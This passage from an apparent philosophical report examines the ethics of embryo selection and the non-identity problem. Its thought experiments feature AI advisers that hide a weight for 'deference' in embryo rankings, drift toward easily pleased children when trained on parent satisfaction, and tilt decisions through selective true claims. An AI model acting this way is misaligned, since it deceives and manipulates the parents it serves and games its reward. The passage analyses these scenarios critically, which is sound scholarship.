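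Selection therefore allows a system trained on satisfaction to succeed by favouring the birth of people who will be easy to please, as well as by changing people so that they are easier to please. Suppose a company trained an embryo adviser on how happy parents said they were a year after the birth. Parents of calm babies who slept well would probably give higher ratings. If the adviser could detect any genetic tendency to calmness, training would push it towards embryos with that tendency, just as training on heartbeats seems to push grading software towards boys. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, and most of the parents would be pleased.

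### An adviser that coerces nobody

A thought experiment invented for this report can help quantify this kind of influence. A company offers couples an AI adviser that ranks their embryos. Couples are free to ignore its advice or not use it at all, and every child born on its recommendation has a life worth living. The adviser turns what a couple say they care about into an index, such as a weighted mix of health and intelligence. But its ranking also includes a trait they didn't ask for, in this case deference, a willingness to go along with whoever is in charge.

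Call the embryo's score on the parents' index *A* and its score on deference *B*. Measure each in standard deviations among one couple's embryos, and assume that they are independent. The adviser ranks by

√(1 − *w*²) × *A* + *w* × *B*,

where *w* is the weight on deference. The squares of the two weights add up to one, so the combined score also has a standard deviation of one, and choosing the top embryo brings the usual expected gain on it. That gain divides between the traits in proportion to their weights. With *w* = 0.3, the first weight is √(1 − 0.09) = 0.954. The parents keep about 95% of the gain they wanted, and deference gets 30% of the gain it would have had if the adviser had selected for nothing else.

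| Weight on the second trait | Share of their gain the parents keep | Share of its possible gain the second trait gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 50% |
| 0.71 (equal weights) | 71% | 71% |

Giving a second trait a small weight reduces the parents' expected gain very little, because their loss grows with the square of the weight while the second trait's gain grows in proportion to it. A couple choosing among five embryos with Nucleus's claimed intelligence score would expect to gain 5.15 IQ points instead of 5.4, a difference no couple could notice. With two embryos, the adviser's recommendation would differ from that of an honest ranking only about one time in ten.

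### From one family to a population

As with polygenic screening, the effect on a generation's average is the gain per child multiplied by uptake, here the share of births in which parents follow the adviser. The result depends heavily on the strength of the selection method, so the next table gives three cases, all with a weight of 0.3. In the first, couples have five embryos and a score that explains 2% of the variation in deference, a reasonable guess at what a score for a personality trait might explain. The second assumes ten embryos and a score as accurate as the one Nucleus claims for intelligence. The third assumes that iterated embryo selection works and could raise deference by 2 SD if laboratories bred for it alone.

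| Method | Gain in deference per child | Average shift at 3% uptake | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five embryos, weak score | 0.035 SD | 0.001 SD | 0.003 SD | 0.017 SD |
| Ten embryos, strong score | 0.14 SD | 0.004 SD | 0.014 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Iterated embryo selection | 0.6 SD | 0.018 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.3 SD |

The largest figure, 0.3 SD at the bottom right, is a modest change in an average, equal to 4.5 points on an IQ scale. But as with the threshold for a disease, a small shift of the whole bell curve greatly changes the number of people at the extremes.

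| Shift in the average | Share above +2 SD | Share above +3 SD | Share below −2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28% | 0.13% | 2.28% |
| 0.1 SD | 2.87% | 0.19% | 1.79% |
| 0.3 SD | 4.46% | 0.35% | 1.07% |

Raising a trait's average by 0.3 SD nearly doubles the share of people more than 2 SD above the old average and multiplies the share above 3 SD by about two and a half. The share more than 2 SD below the old average falls by more than half. For a trait like deference, the lower end may matter more, because the people least willing to go along with authority presumably include many of those who expose wrongdoing in their own organisation or refuse an unjust order. A society could lose half of its least deferential people even though the typical citizen seemed much the same.

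These figures assume that the whole population shifts together. At 50% uptake, half the children would instead shift by 0.6 SD and the other half not at all. About 5.2% of the children would then be above +2 SD, more than in the table, and most of them would come from families that had used the adviser. About 1.4% would be below −2 SD, mostly from families that had not used it.

A weaker method could produce the same shift over a longer period. With ten embryos, a strong score and 50% uptake, the average moves by 0.07 SD a generation, so a shift of 0.3 SD would take about four generations, or more than a century.

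### What the parents could object to

If the company hides the weight on deference, the parents have a clear complaint. They asked for a ranking on their own index and got a different one, and the woman agreed to the transfer of an embryo based on a false description. This would violate a boundary rule, since it involves her body and a decision she did not knowingly make, and it would also violate ordinary law on fraud and medical consent. The complaint doesn't depend on the quarter of an IQ point, and would be just as strong if the extra trait had been curly hair.

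An adviser that manipulated the couple, by falsely telling them that the most deferential embryo was the healthiest or by keeping them talking late at night until they gave in, would also wrong them whatever kind of child they had. Hidden weights can also be detected, though not from one family's records. Someone with the records of a hundred couples could see that the chosen embryos scored higher on deference than the rest of their batches, if they thought to test for it.

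Suppose instead that the company is open about it. Its settings page lists a weight of 0.3 for "cooperative temperament", with an explanation that cooperative children tend to have easier lives and a switch to turn the weight off. Couples who leave the setting alone have consented to it. Nobody has been deceived, and no one's body or property has been used without permission. The effect on the population is the same as before except among couples who turn the weight off, and there may be few of them. Most Danish women accept the prenatal test they are offered, and leaving a default alone takes less effort than having a test. Disclosure may therefore resolve the complaint about hidden weights while barely reducing the shift in the population.

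Rules that protect parents have a similar problem with many small influences. An assistant that people consult about everything could affect when they look for a partner, whose message they answer, whether they have a third child and whether they try IVF. Even an honest adviser must choose which facts to mention. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims mattered more than anything else they measured, so an adviser could tilt a decision using only true statements, by giving ten reasons for one option and four for the other. No single message would count as manipulation, and most users could not tell which messages had affected their decision.

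An AI adviser that influenced who has children would not need embryos or genetic tests. Suppose everybody used it, and its encouragement led the more deferential half of the population to have 5% more children than the other half. Parents, weighted by number of children, would then average about 0.02 SD more deferential than their whole generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation gives a shift of about 0.01 SD in the next generation. That is around nine times the shift from embryo ranking with a weak genetic score at 3% uptake, because a chatbot can reach everyone who might have children and clinics see only a few. It is unknown whether any chatbot could change birth rates by 5%. Singapore did not achieve much more than that with cash and school places, although its government had to announce the policy, and voters could punish the government for it.

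The hardest case for a rule based on consent is when the parents want the same thing as the company. Many people would be glad to have a contented, easygoing child, and an employer, a government, or a company whose products are rated on user satisfaction might like a population that complains little. If all the parents chose such children openly, no obligation to the parents would have been broken. Asking the children would reveal no problem either, because they would say they were happy, as Bob did after his conversion. Bob's earlier self could have objected, but these children would have no earlier selves. Whether other people could object is a separate question.

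### Why the influence is small for now

Uptake limits an adviser's influence the most, since few births follow IVF and many IVF couples have only one or two usable embryos. If half of all transfers fail, the gains in the first two rows of the uptake table shrink by a quarter to a half. Families who use all their embryos have the same children in a different order, as noted in the review of laboratory automation, so an adviser doesn't affect who is born.

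Genetic scores for personality are also weak, explaining at most a few per cent of the variation, and possibly less between siblings. A company that secretly favoured embryos with higher scores for deference today would therefore have little effect on how deferential the children became. The grading programs that clinics use don't use genetic data, and the bias found in them so far concerns sex.

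AI models also change much faster than human generations. A company may replace its model several times in a year, and a bias in one version could vanish in the next, long before the first children grew up. To change a population over four generations, the same bias would have to last a century, through hundreds of new versions and probably the end of the company. An accidental preference in one model is unlikely to last that long, but a preference that comes from the training method could, because each new version trained on parents' satisfaction would acquire it again.

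Competition would dilute the effect if rival advisers favoured different traits. Four companies with equal market shares, each favouring a different trait, would move each trait a quarter as much as one company could. Competition may not remove the bias itself, because an honest rival could offer customers only 5% more of the gain they were looking for, too little to notice in their own child. And if all four companies trained their advisers on the same satisfaction ratings, the advisers might well share the same bias.

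## Who might still have a complaint

All five ways of influencing who is born leave some existing people with a complaint. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a choice cannot wrong the person who exists because of it.

| Case | How it changes who is born | Existing people with a complaint | Does a selected person have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenic laws and incentives | States sterilise some people and pay others to have children | People whom a state sterilised against their will, and their spouses; people the law classed as inferior; children who lost school places | No |
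| Prenatal selection by parents | Couples test a pregnancy and may end it | Women whose families press them to abort; women whom traffickers sell as brides; possibly people living with a condition the state screens for | No |
| Polygenic embryo screening | Couples rank IVF embryos by genetic score | Parents who believed misleading advertisements; women who had extra egg retrievals because of them | Not about the selection, but possibly about pressure to live up to a score |
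| Iterated embryo selection | Laboratories select and cross embryos over several generations | People whose cells a laboratory used without permission; women whose pregnancies it made dangerous | Not about the selection, but yes if a technician damaged the final embryo |
| AI systems | Software suggests partners, ranks embryos or advises on having children | Parents whom the adviser deceived or manipulated | No |

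Many philosophers doubt that the last column can be right. To show that the selection itself wrongs someone, they need what the philosopher Corey Katz calls a "moral claimant", an identifiable individual whom the act harmed or wronged. Two imaginary children, both healthy and with lives worth living, help to test their proposals. The tall child's parents picked the embryo with the highest score for height. The compliant child's parents followed an adviser that favoured compliance, so this child is somewhat more willing than most to do what others ask.

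### A child conceived for sale

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by the philosopher Gregory Kavka that is especially awkward for anyone who thinks the selected person has no complaint. A wealthy man offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. They sign a binding contract and have the child. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Refusing would not have been better for the child, who would never have existed, yet almost everyone agrees with Kavka that the couple's behaviour is outrageous.

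Part of the outrage is easy to explain, because the owner could free the child on any day and the couple could break the contract and keep the baby. All of them mistreat an existing person whom they could treat better. The non-identity argument defends only the decision to sign and conceive. But if both parents died on the day of the birth, before they could hand the child over, most people would probably still think that they had wronged it by conceiving on those terms, and that judgement needs another explanation.

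### Harm without a better alternative

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), Harman rejects the claim that an action harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. She imagines a man whose suffering in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life went better than it otherwise would have. He does not wish that it had never happened, but the Nazis still harmed him impermissibly. Harman thinks this would be true even if they had foreseen the benefit and acted for his sake. So being glad about an outcome, and better off for it, does not prove that a person has no complaint.

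On Harman's account, an action harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if she would not have existed without it. Harman measures harm against a healthy state of body and mind. A surgeon who removes an appendix harms the patient by cutting her open, but the operation is permissible because it prevents something worse. Benefits that merely accompany a harm don't justify it as easily.

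Harman applies this to two women. Tammy has a temporary condition that will make any child she conceives now deaf. She could conceive a hearing child if she waited two months, but she doesn't wait. Patty, whose condition is permanent, also conceives. On Harman's view both women harm their children, but Patty's action is less bad, because she could only have avoided the harm by not conceiving at all. Tammy could have given similar benefits to a child without the harm. *Harming as Causing Harm* calls choices about whether to have a child at all the hard cases. A couple choosing among five embryos are in Tammy's position, while a couple whose only usable embryo carries a serious disorder are closer to Patty's.

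The tall child has no complaint on this account, because being tall is not a harm. Harman holds that we have strong reasons to create the least seriously harmed child we can, but not the happiest or most perfect. But if the parents passed over a healthier embryo to gain a few centimetres, and the child develops the heart disease that her score predicted, she could object that they caused her illness when another choice would have given someone a life without it. The compliant child has no complaint either, unless she is so compliant that she cannot refuse anybody, which would fall short of a healthy mental state.

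Some philosophers think Harman defines harm too broadly. Matthew Hanser argues that a person can suffer a harm without anyone having harmed them. On his view, an agent harms someone only if they stand in the right relation to the harm, and they may not when the cause is a genetic disorder. A clinic that transfers an embryo, for example, did not introduce the faulty gene. Harman answers that we have a reason against an action that will lead to a bad result, even if we are not responsible for the factor that produces that result. *Harming and Wronging in Creating* proposes a narrower test, on which a burden counts as a harm only if it can be separated from the overall benefit of existing. A tendency that runs through someone's whole character, such as compliance, would be hard to separate in this way.

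Parfit's objection is harder to answer. He points out that Tammy acts wrongly only because she could have had a different child without the condition, so the harm to her own child cannot fully explain why her act is wrong. Harman replies that harm never fully explains why an act is wrong, since one must also show that nothing outweighs it. That is true of harm in general, but the deciding fact in Tammy's case is how well some other child would have fared, and her own child can hardly complain about that.

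### Rights that nobody could honour

James Woodward bases the complaint on rights instead. He describes an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent has still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination. Someone can therefore have a complaint about an act that left them better off.

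Woodward also thinks that people should not take on duties they cannot meet. A teenager who knows she cannot give a child what a mother owes should not conceive, much as nobody should make a promise they know they cannot keep. Kavka's couple do exactly this, since any child born under their contract has a right to freedom that the couple have already agreed to ignore.

Parfit replies that a person who is glad to be alive would waive the right. He bases this on a comparison with surgeons, who may assume that an unconscious patient in immediate need of heart surgery consents. But the surgeon operates because nothing else would prevent the patient's death, whereas Kavka's couple had nobody to rescue when they signed the contract. Their child, born a slave, could be glad to exist and still refuse to excuse the contract.

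A further case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy poses a harder problem. A couple are slaves who cannot escape, so any child of theirs will be a slave too. Their child has the same right to freedom as the child of Kavka's couple, and they are equally unable to secure it, but it is hard to believe that they do wrong by having a child. Hallie Liberto has developed one explanation, which is that Kavka's couple exploit their child and the enslaved couple do not.

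The tall child's parents can honour every right the child has, so on Woodward's account the child has no complaint. The same is true of the compliant child if the parents only hoped for an easy baby. But the compliant child might complain of exploitation if a company favoured compliant embryos because compliant adults would be cheaper to employ or less likely to leave a bad service. The company would then be creating people partly to take advantage of them, as Kavka's couple did, though far less cruelly. This is probably the compliant child's best complaint, but it depends on the company's purpose. An adviser that drifted towards compliant children because their parents gave higher ratings would have the same effect on births without anyone intending to exploit the children.

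### Duties to whoever fills the role

The philosopher Rahul Kumar starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. According to *Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin 2024), Kumar argues that we judge such principles from the standpoints of types of person, and that it makes no difference which individual later occupies a standpoint. In one of his examples, we can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing who will take the job, and whoever takes it can complain if the employer breaks the rules. Similarly, prospective parents would owe certain things to whoever becomes their child.

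This gives Kavka's slave a complaint, since anyone in the position of a couple's child could reject a principle that let the couple sell the child. The tall child has no obvious reason to reject a principle that lets parents select for height, provided they don't sacrifice health for it. The compliant child has a better case, because Scanlon's theory relies on people's ability to object to how others treat them, and anyone could reasonably reject a principle that let others breed people less inclined to object. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) applies Scanlon's theory to policies that create a risk of seriously compromised lives. Its approach would therefore apply to a laboratory that sold thousands of embryos from one untested line, even if most of the children turned out well.

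Martin is sympathetic but argues that the approach fails on either of two readings. If the objection belongs to the type, then something that is not a person has a reason, but only particular people have reasons. If it belongs to the individual, but only because the policy is bad for people of her type, it is not the kind of personal reason that Scanlon's theory requires. A worker on a dangerous machine has a reason of her own to want a guard on it, because she could have done the same job more safely. But a person who exists only because a laboratory took a risk has no such reason to wish it had been more careful, because it would then have produced someone else. Kumar explains why the laboratory should have been careful, but not why this person in particular is entitled to complain.

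### What a child is owed

In *Persons in Prospect*, David Velleman goes further than Parfit and argues that nothing done before a person's birth can harm or benefit them, even if the same person would have existed either way. On his view, losing a future harms me only if some past self of mine could have looked forward to that future, and nobody has a past self before birth. This seems to mean that if parents edited a hearing embryo to make it deaf, their child could not claim that they had harmed her, which few people will accept.

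Velleman bases the child's complaint on a parental duty rather than on harm. A kitten is born with most of what it needs to live well, but a human child needs years of help to acquire the abilities that make up a good life, and will suffer if this fails. Parents put the child in this predicament, as Velleman calls it, so they have a stronger duty to help than others do, just as someone who pushes a child into the deep end of a swimming pool has a stronger duty than the bystanders. They must also be able to provide for the child adequately before having it. Velleman's test of adequacy is whether the provision shows "due consideration for the importance of human life", not how happy the child can expect to be or what the same child might otherwise have had. He argues that human life, like art, is worth creating well if it is worth creating at all. A child whose parents fall short has a complaint,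 even if the child is glad to be alive.

Kavka's couple fail this test because they put a child into the predicament having already promised not to help. The tall child's parents pass it if they mean to raise the child properly, although choosing a child mainly for height might seem frivolous. For the compliant child, the answer depends on how strong the trait is. Velleman thinks of suffering as a defeat of the will, in which people become helpless before their circumstances. Breeding people to submit would damage what he thinks gives a human life its importance. But even if an adviser had strong genetic scores, a hidden preference like the one in the thought experiment would make a child only about 0.14 SD more compliant, which would leave the child's will intact.

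The weakness of Velleman's account is that its standard is vague. He argues, for example, that adequate provision includes knowing one's biological parents, but he admits that he cannot prove this from moral principles and relies instead on a near-universal human practice. People who disagree about what due consideration requires will also disagree about whether a selected person has a complaint.

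### The sole author of a life

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic design because it could affect how people understand themselves. He thought that people need to see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives to live as free and equal members of a moral community. A teenager who learns that somebody else chose some of her traits in advance may find that person's intentions in what she had taken to be her own nature. She also stands in an unequal relation to the designer that she can't reverse or escape. Habermas allowed an exception for preventing serious disease, because one may assume that the future person would agree, but it doesn't cover traits like height or compliance.

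The usual reply is that nobody is the author of their own genes. Chance decides most of them, and parents already influence the rest by choosing a partner, then shape the child further through language, religion and schooling. Habermas answered that a child can argue with an upbringing and later reject it, but cannot argue with a genome. This contrast is too sharp, because a small child can do little to contest an upbringing and some of its effects last for life, while a genetic tendency leaves plenty of room for choice. Selection also gives parents less control over the genome than editing does, because they pick one of a few genomes that chance has produced. After 20 rounds of breeding in a laboratory, that difference would be much smaller.

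The reply does not remove the whole objection. Someone who dislikes being short has nobody to blame if it happened by chance, but if someone else chose their height, they can ask what gave that person the right. The number of other people affected makes no difference to whether I am the author of my own life, but Habermas was also concerned about power, and that does change when a single system has influenced millions of births. Parents want different things, so their choices partly cancel out across a society, and a child can ask her own parents to explain themselves. One company's setting would push every child in the same direction, and hardly any of them could question the people who chose it, or would be as inclined to try if the trait were compliance.

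So the objection is stronger at that scale, but it has become a complaint about one company's power over a generation, and people the system never selected could make the same complaint. It also has an odd gap, because Habermas said the damage comes from what the young person learns, so a company that kept its selection secret would seem to do less damage than one that disclosed it.

### The embryos that a clinic discards

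Some people think the victims of embryo selection are the embryos that clinics throw away, because they believe an early embryo is already a person. Robert George and Christopher Tollefsen defend this view of the embryo in *Embryo* (2008) without appealing to religion. They argue that an egg or a sperm is part of someone else's body, whereas an embryo is a complete human organism that directs its own growth. Every adult, they say, was once an embryo just as every adult was once a baby. They also argue that human worth cannot depend on abilities such as reasoning, because people have these in different degrees and newborn babies have hardly any. In their view, it must come from being human, which an embryo already is.

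The main reply is that an embryo of five or six days has no brain and has never felt or wanted anything, so nothing can matter to it. Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that each of us is a mind that depends on a living brain, and began to exist only when that brain could support consciousness. If so, none of us was ever an early embryo, although our bodies began as one. An embryo can also split into twins during its first two weeks or so, which makes it harder to see it as one particular person from the start. The point about newborn babies does not help George and Tollefsen much, because a baby is conscious and can suffer. The reply seems convincing for embryos in a clinic, but less so for abortions late in pregnancy.

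Harman takes a position between the two, arguing that an early fetus has moral status now if it will become a person, but not if it will die early. On that view a discarded embryo has no complaint, because the clinic's decision to discard it ensures that it will never become a person. Critics find it strange that discarding an embryo could remove the status that would have made discarding it wrong.

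If George and Tollefsen are right, step 2 of the non-identity argument fails for embryo selection, because the selected person already existed when the clinic made its choice. She still has no complaint, because being chosen from a batch in which others died was very good for her. The discarded embryos would have a complaint, but it would have nothing to do with height or compliance. Discarding an embryo at random would wrong it just as much, and a couple who transferred every embryo in order of its score would wrong none of them.

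### No complaint and therefore no wrong

David Boonin accepts the argument's conclusion. He holds that a choice is permissible if it harms nobody and violates nobody's rights, even when it produces a worse-off person in place of a better-off one. He acknowledges that the argument has "a conclusion that virtually everyone rejects", although most people seem to accept its premises. He thinks people reject the conclusion out of habit. When someone is badly off because of what another person did, they are usually worse off than they would otherwise have been. This isn't true in non-identity cases, but he thinks we find that hard to keep in mind and so mistakenly see a victim.

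David Heyd reaches a similar position by a different argument. He holds that moral duties require people to whom we owe them, and that until we create someone, we decide whether they will have any moral status. He concludes that creating people falls outside ordinary ethics, so it is neither permissible nor wrong.

The view that nobody is wronged is most convincing in cases of embryo selection. If your mother could have married a taller, cleverer and healthier man, almost nobody would think she wronged you by marrying your father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "no wrong" verdict as most plausible for ordinary family choices like this. Choosing a tall embryo seems no worse than choosing a tall husband. The tall child suffers nothing and has no unmet right, so there is no bad outcome to explain. The alternative theories also have problems. On Harman's view every parent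 harms every child a little, and on Woodward's it is hard to excuse the enslaved couple for having a child.

The position is much less convincing for Kavka's slave and for Depletion, where a society uses up its resources and leaves later people worse off. Boonin's explanation of our resistance is hard to test, and philosophers who have studied the argument for years and feel clear about the distinction still think Depletion is wrong. Heyd's version has a further problem, because some of what he writes suggests that parents who control whether a child exists cannot harm that child, even if they could have given the same child a better life. That would mean a couple who chose a bad time to implant a frozen embryo did not harm their child, and it is hard to see why their control over the child's existence should excuse them.

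Inferring that an act isn't wrong because nobody has a complaint also assumes that every wrong act wrongs somebody. Parfit rejects that assumption because he believes in impersonal reasons. Neither Boonin nor Heyd excuses an act's harm to people who would exist anyway, such as the women whom traffickers sell as brides.

### How much applied ethics can rest on non-identity

Lawlor (2015), in *Questioning the Significance of the Non-identity Problem in Applied Ethics*, complains that writers on medical ethics often treat this dispute as settled. He distinguishes three things that go by the same name. The non-identity effect is the fact that a different choice would have produced a different child, which almost nobody disputes. The non-identity problem is the puzzle of why some of these choices seem wrong anyway. The non-identity argument is Boonin's solution, that we should give up the feeling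 that they are wrong. Writers who point to the effect and conclude that a practice is acceptable have adopted the argument, usually without defending it.

One of Lawlor's examples comes from Imogen Goold and Julian Savulescu, who defend freezing eggs for non-medical reasons and write that the non-identity problem greatly weakens worries about the child's welfare. Tony Hope, discussing parents who select a deaf embryo, says that normal intuition is wrong because it rests on false metaphysics. Lawlor objects that both cite a problem Parfit made famous without mentioning that Parfit drew the opposite lesson, keeping the intuition and looking for a principle to explain it. Doctors and lawyers who read such passages would reasonably suppose that philosophers agree, when the nearest thing to a consensus is that nobody has solved the problem.

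Lawlor acknowledges that neither Hope nor Savulescu thinks every choice is acceptable so long as the child is unharmed. Hope cares about overall welfare, and Savulescu holds that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. But Lawlor questions whether a reason is weak because it is impersonal. Goold and Savulescu say that impersonal reasons are usually taken to have less force than harm to a child, and Savulescu concludes that only an important social harm could justify interfering with parents' choices. Parfit judged the two medical programmes equally worthwhile, so he would not accept that impersonal reasons have less force.

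Under the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's liberalism, the state could restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He considered a couple who deliberately conceive a child with a serious and permanent impairment when they could have had a healthy one by waiting a month. The couple harm nobody, so his principle gave the state no ground to intervene. Feinberg could not accept that, so he made a "clear categorical exception" for such births, though Lawlor doubts that he was entirely happy with it.

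## Limits that protect a population

Some principles avoid Feinberg's difficulty by comparing whole outcomes rather than looking for a person who was harmed. Others count the combined harm that many families' choices do to everyone else. Lawmakers have also banned some practices outright. The AI adviser in the earlier thought experiment is a hard test for all of these limits because it tells parents that it slightly favours deferential embryos, coerces nobody, and leaves both the parents and their children content.

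### Parfit's same-number principle

Parfit's own proposal, the Same Number Quality Claim (Q), applies when the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes. It holds that the outcome whose people would be worse off is the worse one, even if it is worse for nobody. Q explains why the 14-year-old girl should have waited, and why testing for Condition K before conception deserves funding.

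Parfit's principle Q does not cover choices that change the number of people, such as sterilisation laws and Singapore's payments, which affected how many people were born as well as which ones. He spent decades looking for a wider principle and never found one that satisfied him. Ranking outcomes by total well-being, for example, would favour a large enough population whose lives were barely worth living over a smaller one whose members flourished. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

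Where Q does apply, it often favours selection. A Cypriot couple who have a healthy child instead of one with thalassaemia make the outcome slightly better, and a laboratory that could safely breed much healthier children would make it better still.

If deferential children led slightly happier lives and nothing else changed, Q would favour the adviser too. An opponent could answer that a country with fewer people willing to refuse an unjust order may be governed worse, and that Q takes account of everyone's life, including those of later generations. This is a good answer, but it depends on a forecast over a century or more that nobody can make with confidence. The company, meanwhile, could point to contented children who already exist.

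### Procreative beneficence

Savulescu gave parents similar advice in 2001. Under his principle of procreative beneficence, couples should select the child, of those they could have, "who is expected to have the best life" on the available information. He applied this to genes for intelligence as well as disease. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, described the principle as a "significant moral reason" that other reasons can outweigh.

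Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, accuses Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations. Savulescu had compared his advice to telling someone to stop smoking. If that means only that smoking is a poor way to live long, it does not bind a smoker who values the pleasure more. If it means that smoking is morally wrong, the smoker ought to stop regardless of his preferences. Similarly, procreative beneficence might only tell parents to choose the embryo they already think best. If it is an obligation, parents who choose otherwise do wrong, other people may tell them so, and the state has the beginnings of a case for compelling them. *Is procreative beneficence obligatory?* makes the same point, noting that we can have moral reasons to do generous things without any duty to do them.

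Sparrow also thinks such an obligation would be too demanding. We don't blame parents for not spending all their spare income on their children's education, or for not teaching them English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. It would be odd if parents had to do the most they could for a child before conception but not afterwards.

Sparrow's most important objection, as far as an AI adviser is concerned, is about the word "best". If a good life means pleasure, parents should choose whatever brain chemistry feels best. If it means satisfied desires, the surest method is to have children who want little, so parents should favour genes that depress ambition or curiosity. Sparrow presents this as a result no sensible theory should accept, but an adviser trained on parents' or children's satisfaction could drift towards it by itself. A list of objective goods, such as love and wisdom, avoids the problem,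 but people disagree about how to weigh them. Counting the options open to a child doesn't settle the matter either, since the same child cannot have the build of both a champion jockey and a champion basketball player.

Savulescu has replied that critics take the principle to be stronger than it is. *Understanding procreative beneficence* (2016) compares it to "you should give your child the best education", which few people take as an absolute command. Parents may also weigh justice, uncertainty about what is good and their own interests. Savulescu concedes that the principle needs an account of human well-being and depends on impersonal reasons, and treats these as the two best objections.

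This answers the complaint that the principle demands too much, but it leaves open whose idea of a good life will guide the ranking. Most couples have no worked-out theory of well-being, so in practice they would rely on the company's measure.

Sparrow also argues that "best" leaves no room for variety, so in an ideal world everyone would choose the same kind of child, perhaps even clones of a single perfect embryo. Couples choosing among their own embryos would reduce variety far less than this. If every child were selected from ten embryos using a score as accurate as Nucleus claims its intelligence score is, average IQ would rise by about 7 points, but its standard deviation would fall only from 15 to about 14.5. Laboratories selling everyone embryos from one highly selected line would come much closer to the uniformity Sparrow fears.

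Prejudice is a harder problem for Savulescu. In a racist society, a child with fairer skin may expect an easier life, so his principle gives parents a reason to select for fair skin. Sparrow points out that if parents everywhere did so, racial minorities could disappear within a generation or two. Savulescu had suggested that a shortage of girls would eventually correct itself as men struggled to find wives. Sparrow replies that no such correction would protect a shrinking racial minority, whose members would probably be treated worse as their numbers fell. Savulescu also argues that we should fight discrimination and leave parents alone, but this does not remove the reason his principle gives them. Sparrow thinks injustice cancels any obligation to take such disadvantages into account.

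*Well-being, Disability, and Choosing Children* (Barker and Wilson, 2018) accepts Savulescu and Kahane's principle of procreative beneficence for the sake of argument, but denies that it gives parents a general reason to select against disability. It would do so only if most disabilities substantially reduced well-being, and Barker and Wilson think most people without disabilities greatly overestimate the effect. They cite a 1992 study of people with spinal cord injuries in which life satisfaction had no significant link with the extent of paralysis. Savulescu and Kahane can accept such findings because their principle concerns expected well-being and does not favour normal bodies as such. The evidence therefore counts against treating all disabilities alike, but it is weaker against selecting to avoid a particular condition, such as an anaemia that requires lifelong transfusions.

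### Choices that are good for each child and bad for all

Parents who follow procreative beneficence perfectly can still make everyone worse off. Gyngell and Douglas (2014), in *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, call this a collective-action problem and give height as their first example. Tall men tend to earn more and are more likely to have a long-term partner, but these advantages come from being taller than other people. If all parents had taller sons, nobody would gain an advantage over the others, and everybody would pay for more food and fuel and larger vehicles.

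An example with invented numbers shows why parents would select for height anyway. Suppose a child gains 2 units from being taller than everyone else and loses 2 from being shorter, and that selecting for height means losing 1 unit in money or health.

| | Nobody else selects for height | Everybody else does |
|---|---|---|
| You select for height | +1 | −1 |
| You do not | 0 | −2 |

A child does better by 1 if their family selects, whatever other families do. So every family selects, and every child ends up at −1, when all would have been at 0 if no family had selected. Better information would not help, because no family has made a mistake.

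A race to have taller children would probably stop at some point. Gyngell and Douglas note that very tall people have more heart trouble and can find it harder to attract partners, and that for women the link between height and happiness disappears once researchers allow for health and income. Higher intelligence may win a child a university place that another child then loses, but it may also help a researcher find a treatment that benefits both. A ban on selecting for any trait that gives an advantage would therefore be too broad.

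Loss of diversity is a different danger, because the selected trait may benefit each child. One form of the gene *CCR5* protects against HIV, and many parents might choose it. If nearly everyone had it, a new infection that was worse for people with that form would endanger almost the whole population at once. Gyngell and Douglas add that a severe epidemic also harms people who stay healthy, by disrupting hospitals and supplies. Thalassaemia is a real example of such a trade-off. Carriers became common around the Mediterranean because the variant helps protect them against malaria.

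Selecting embryos could remove a single variant much faster than sterilisation could. If a carrier and a non-carrier have five embryos, the chance that all five carry the variant is 1 in 32, whereas half of such couples' children would carry it without selection. If every couple screened five embryos and avoided a rare variant, it would lose about 94% of its copies in one generation. At today's IVF rates the loss would be under 3%. Sterilising only the people affected by a rare recessive condition takes a hundred generations or more to halve the variant's frequency. The potential speed of embryo selection is a good reason to help carriers have healthy children, as Cyprus does, without trying to reduce the number of carriers.

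Gyngell and Douglas extend the argument to personality. Most parents want a happy child, so they might select against genes that dispose people to depression or introversion. But diverse teams can solve problems better than teams of people who think alike, and some studies link depression to more analytical thinking. The evidence on diversity comes from small teams, and nobody knows how many introverts a country needs. Asking parents to accept a higher risk of depression in their child would require much stronger evidence.

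Deference fits this pattern. A deferential child may have an easier life, and one more such child makes no noticeable difference. But if an adviser halved the number of people least inclined to defer, more wrongdoing would go unreported, harming many people who would have been born whatever the adviser did. For example, a woman who is 20 when the adviser launches may be 60 when the first large group of selected children are running hospitals and police forces. Gyngell and Douglas make the same point about epidemics, where the harm makes some existing people worse off than they would otherwise have been, unless it takes a very long time to appear.

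Protecting the population seems to be the best ground for limiting an AI that advises on embryo selection. It doesn't depend on a complaint from the selected child or on a theory of the best life, but it does need evidence that the selected trait matters to other people and that the population is shifting.

### Nozick's supermarket with one adviser

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" that would meet parents' individual orders within certain moral limits. He thought biologists who worried about which types of person to design had overlooked this possibility. For him, the system's great virtue was that no "centralized decision" would fix future human types.

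Nozick argues that parents should be free to choose their children's traits, and that because millions of parents choose separately, no single person's mistakes or ambitions shape the population. If most parents consult one company's software, they are still free, but their choices are no longer separate. The software's settings then have much of the influence over the population that Nozick hoped nobody would have. Separate choices can also distort a population, as when Chinese and Indian couples with a common preference for sons skewed the sex ratio without any central direction.

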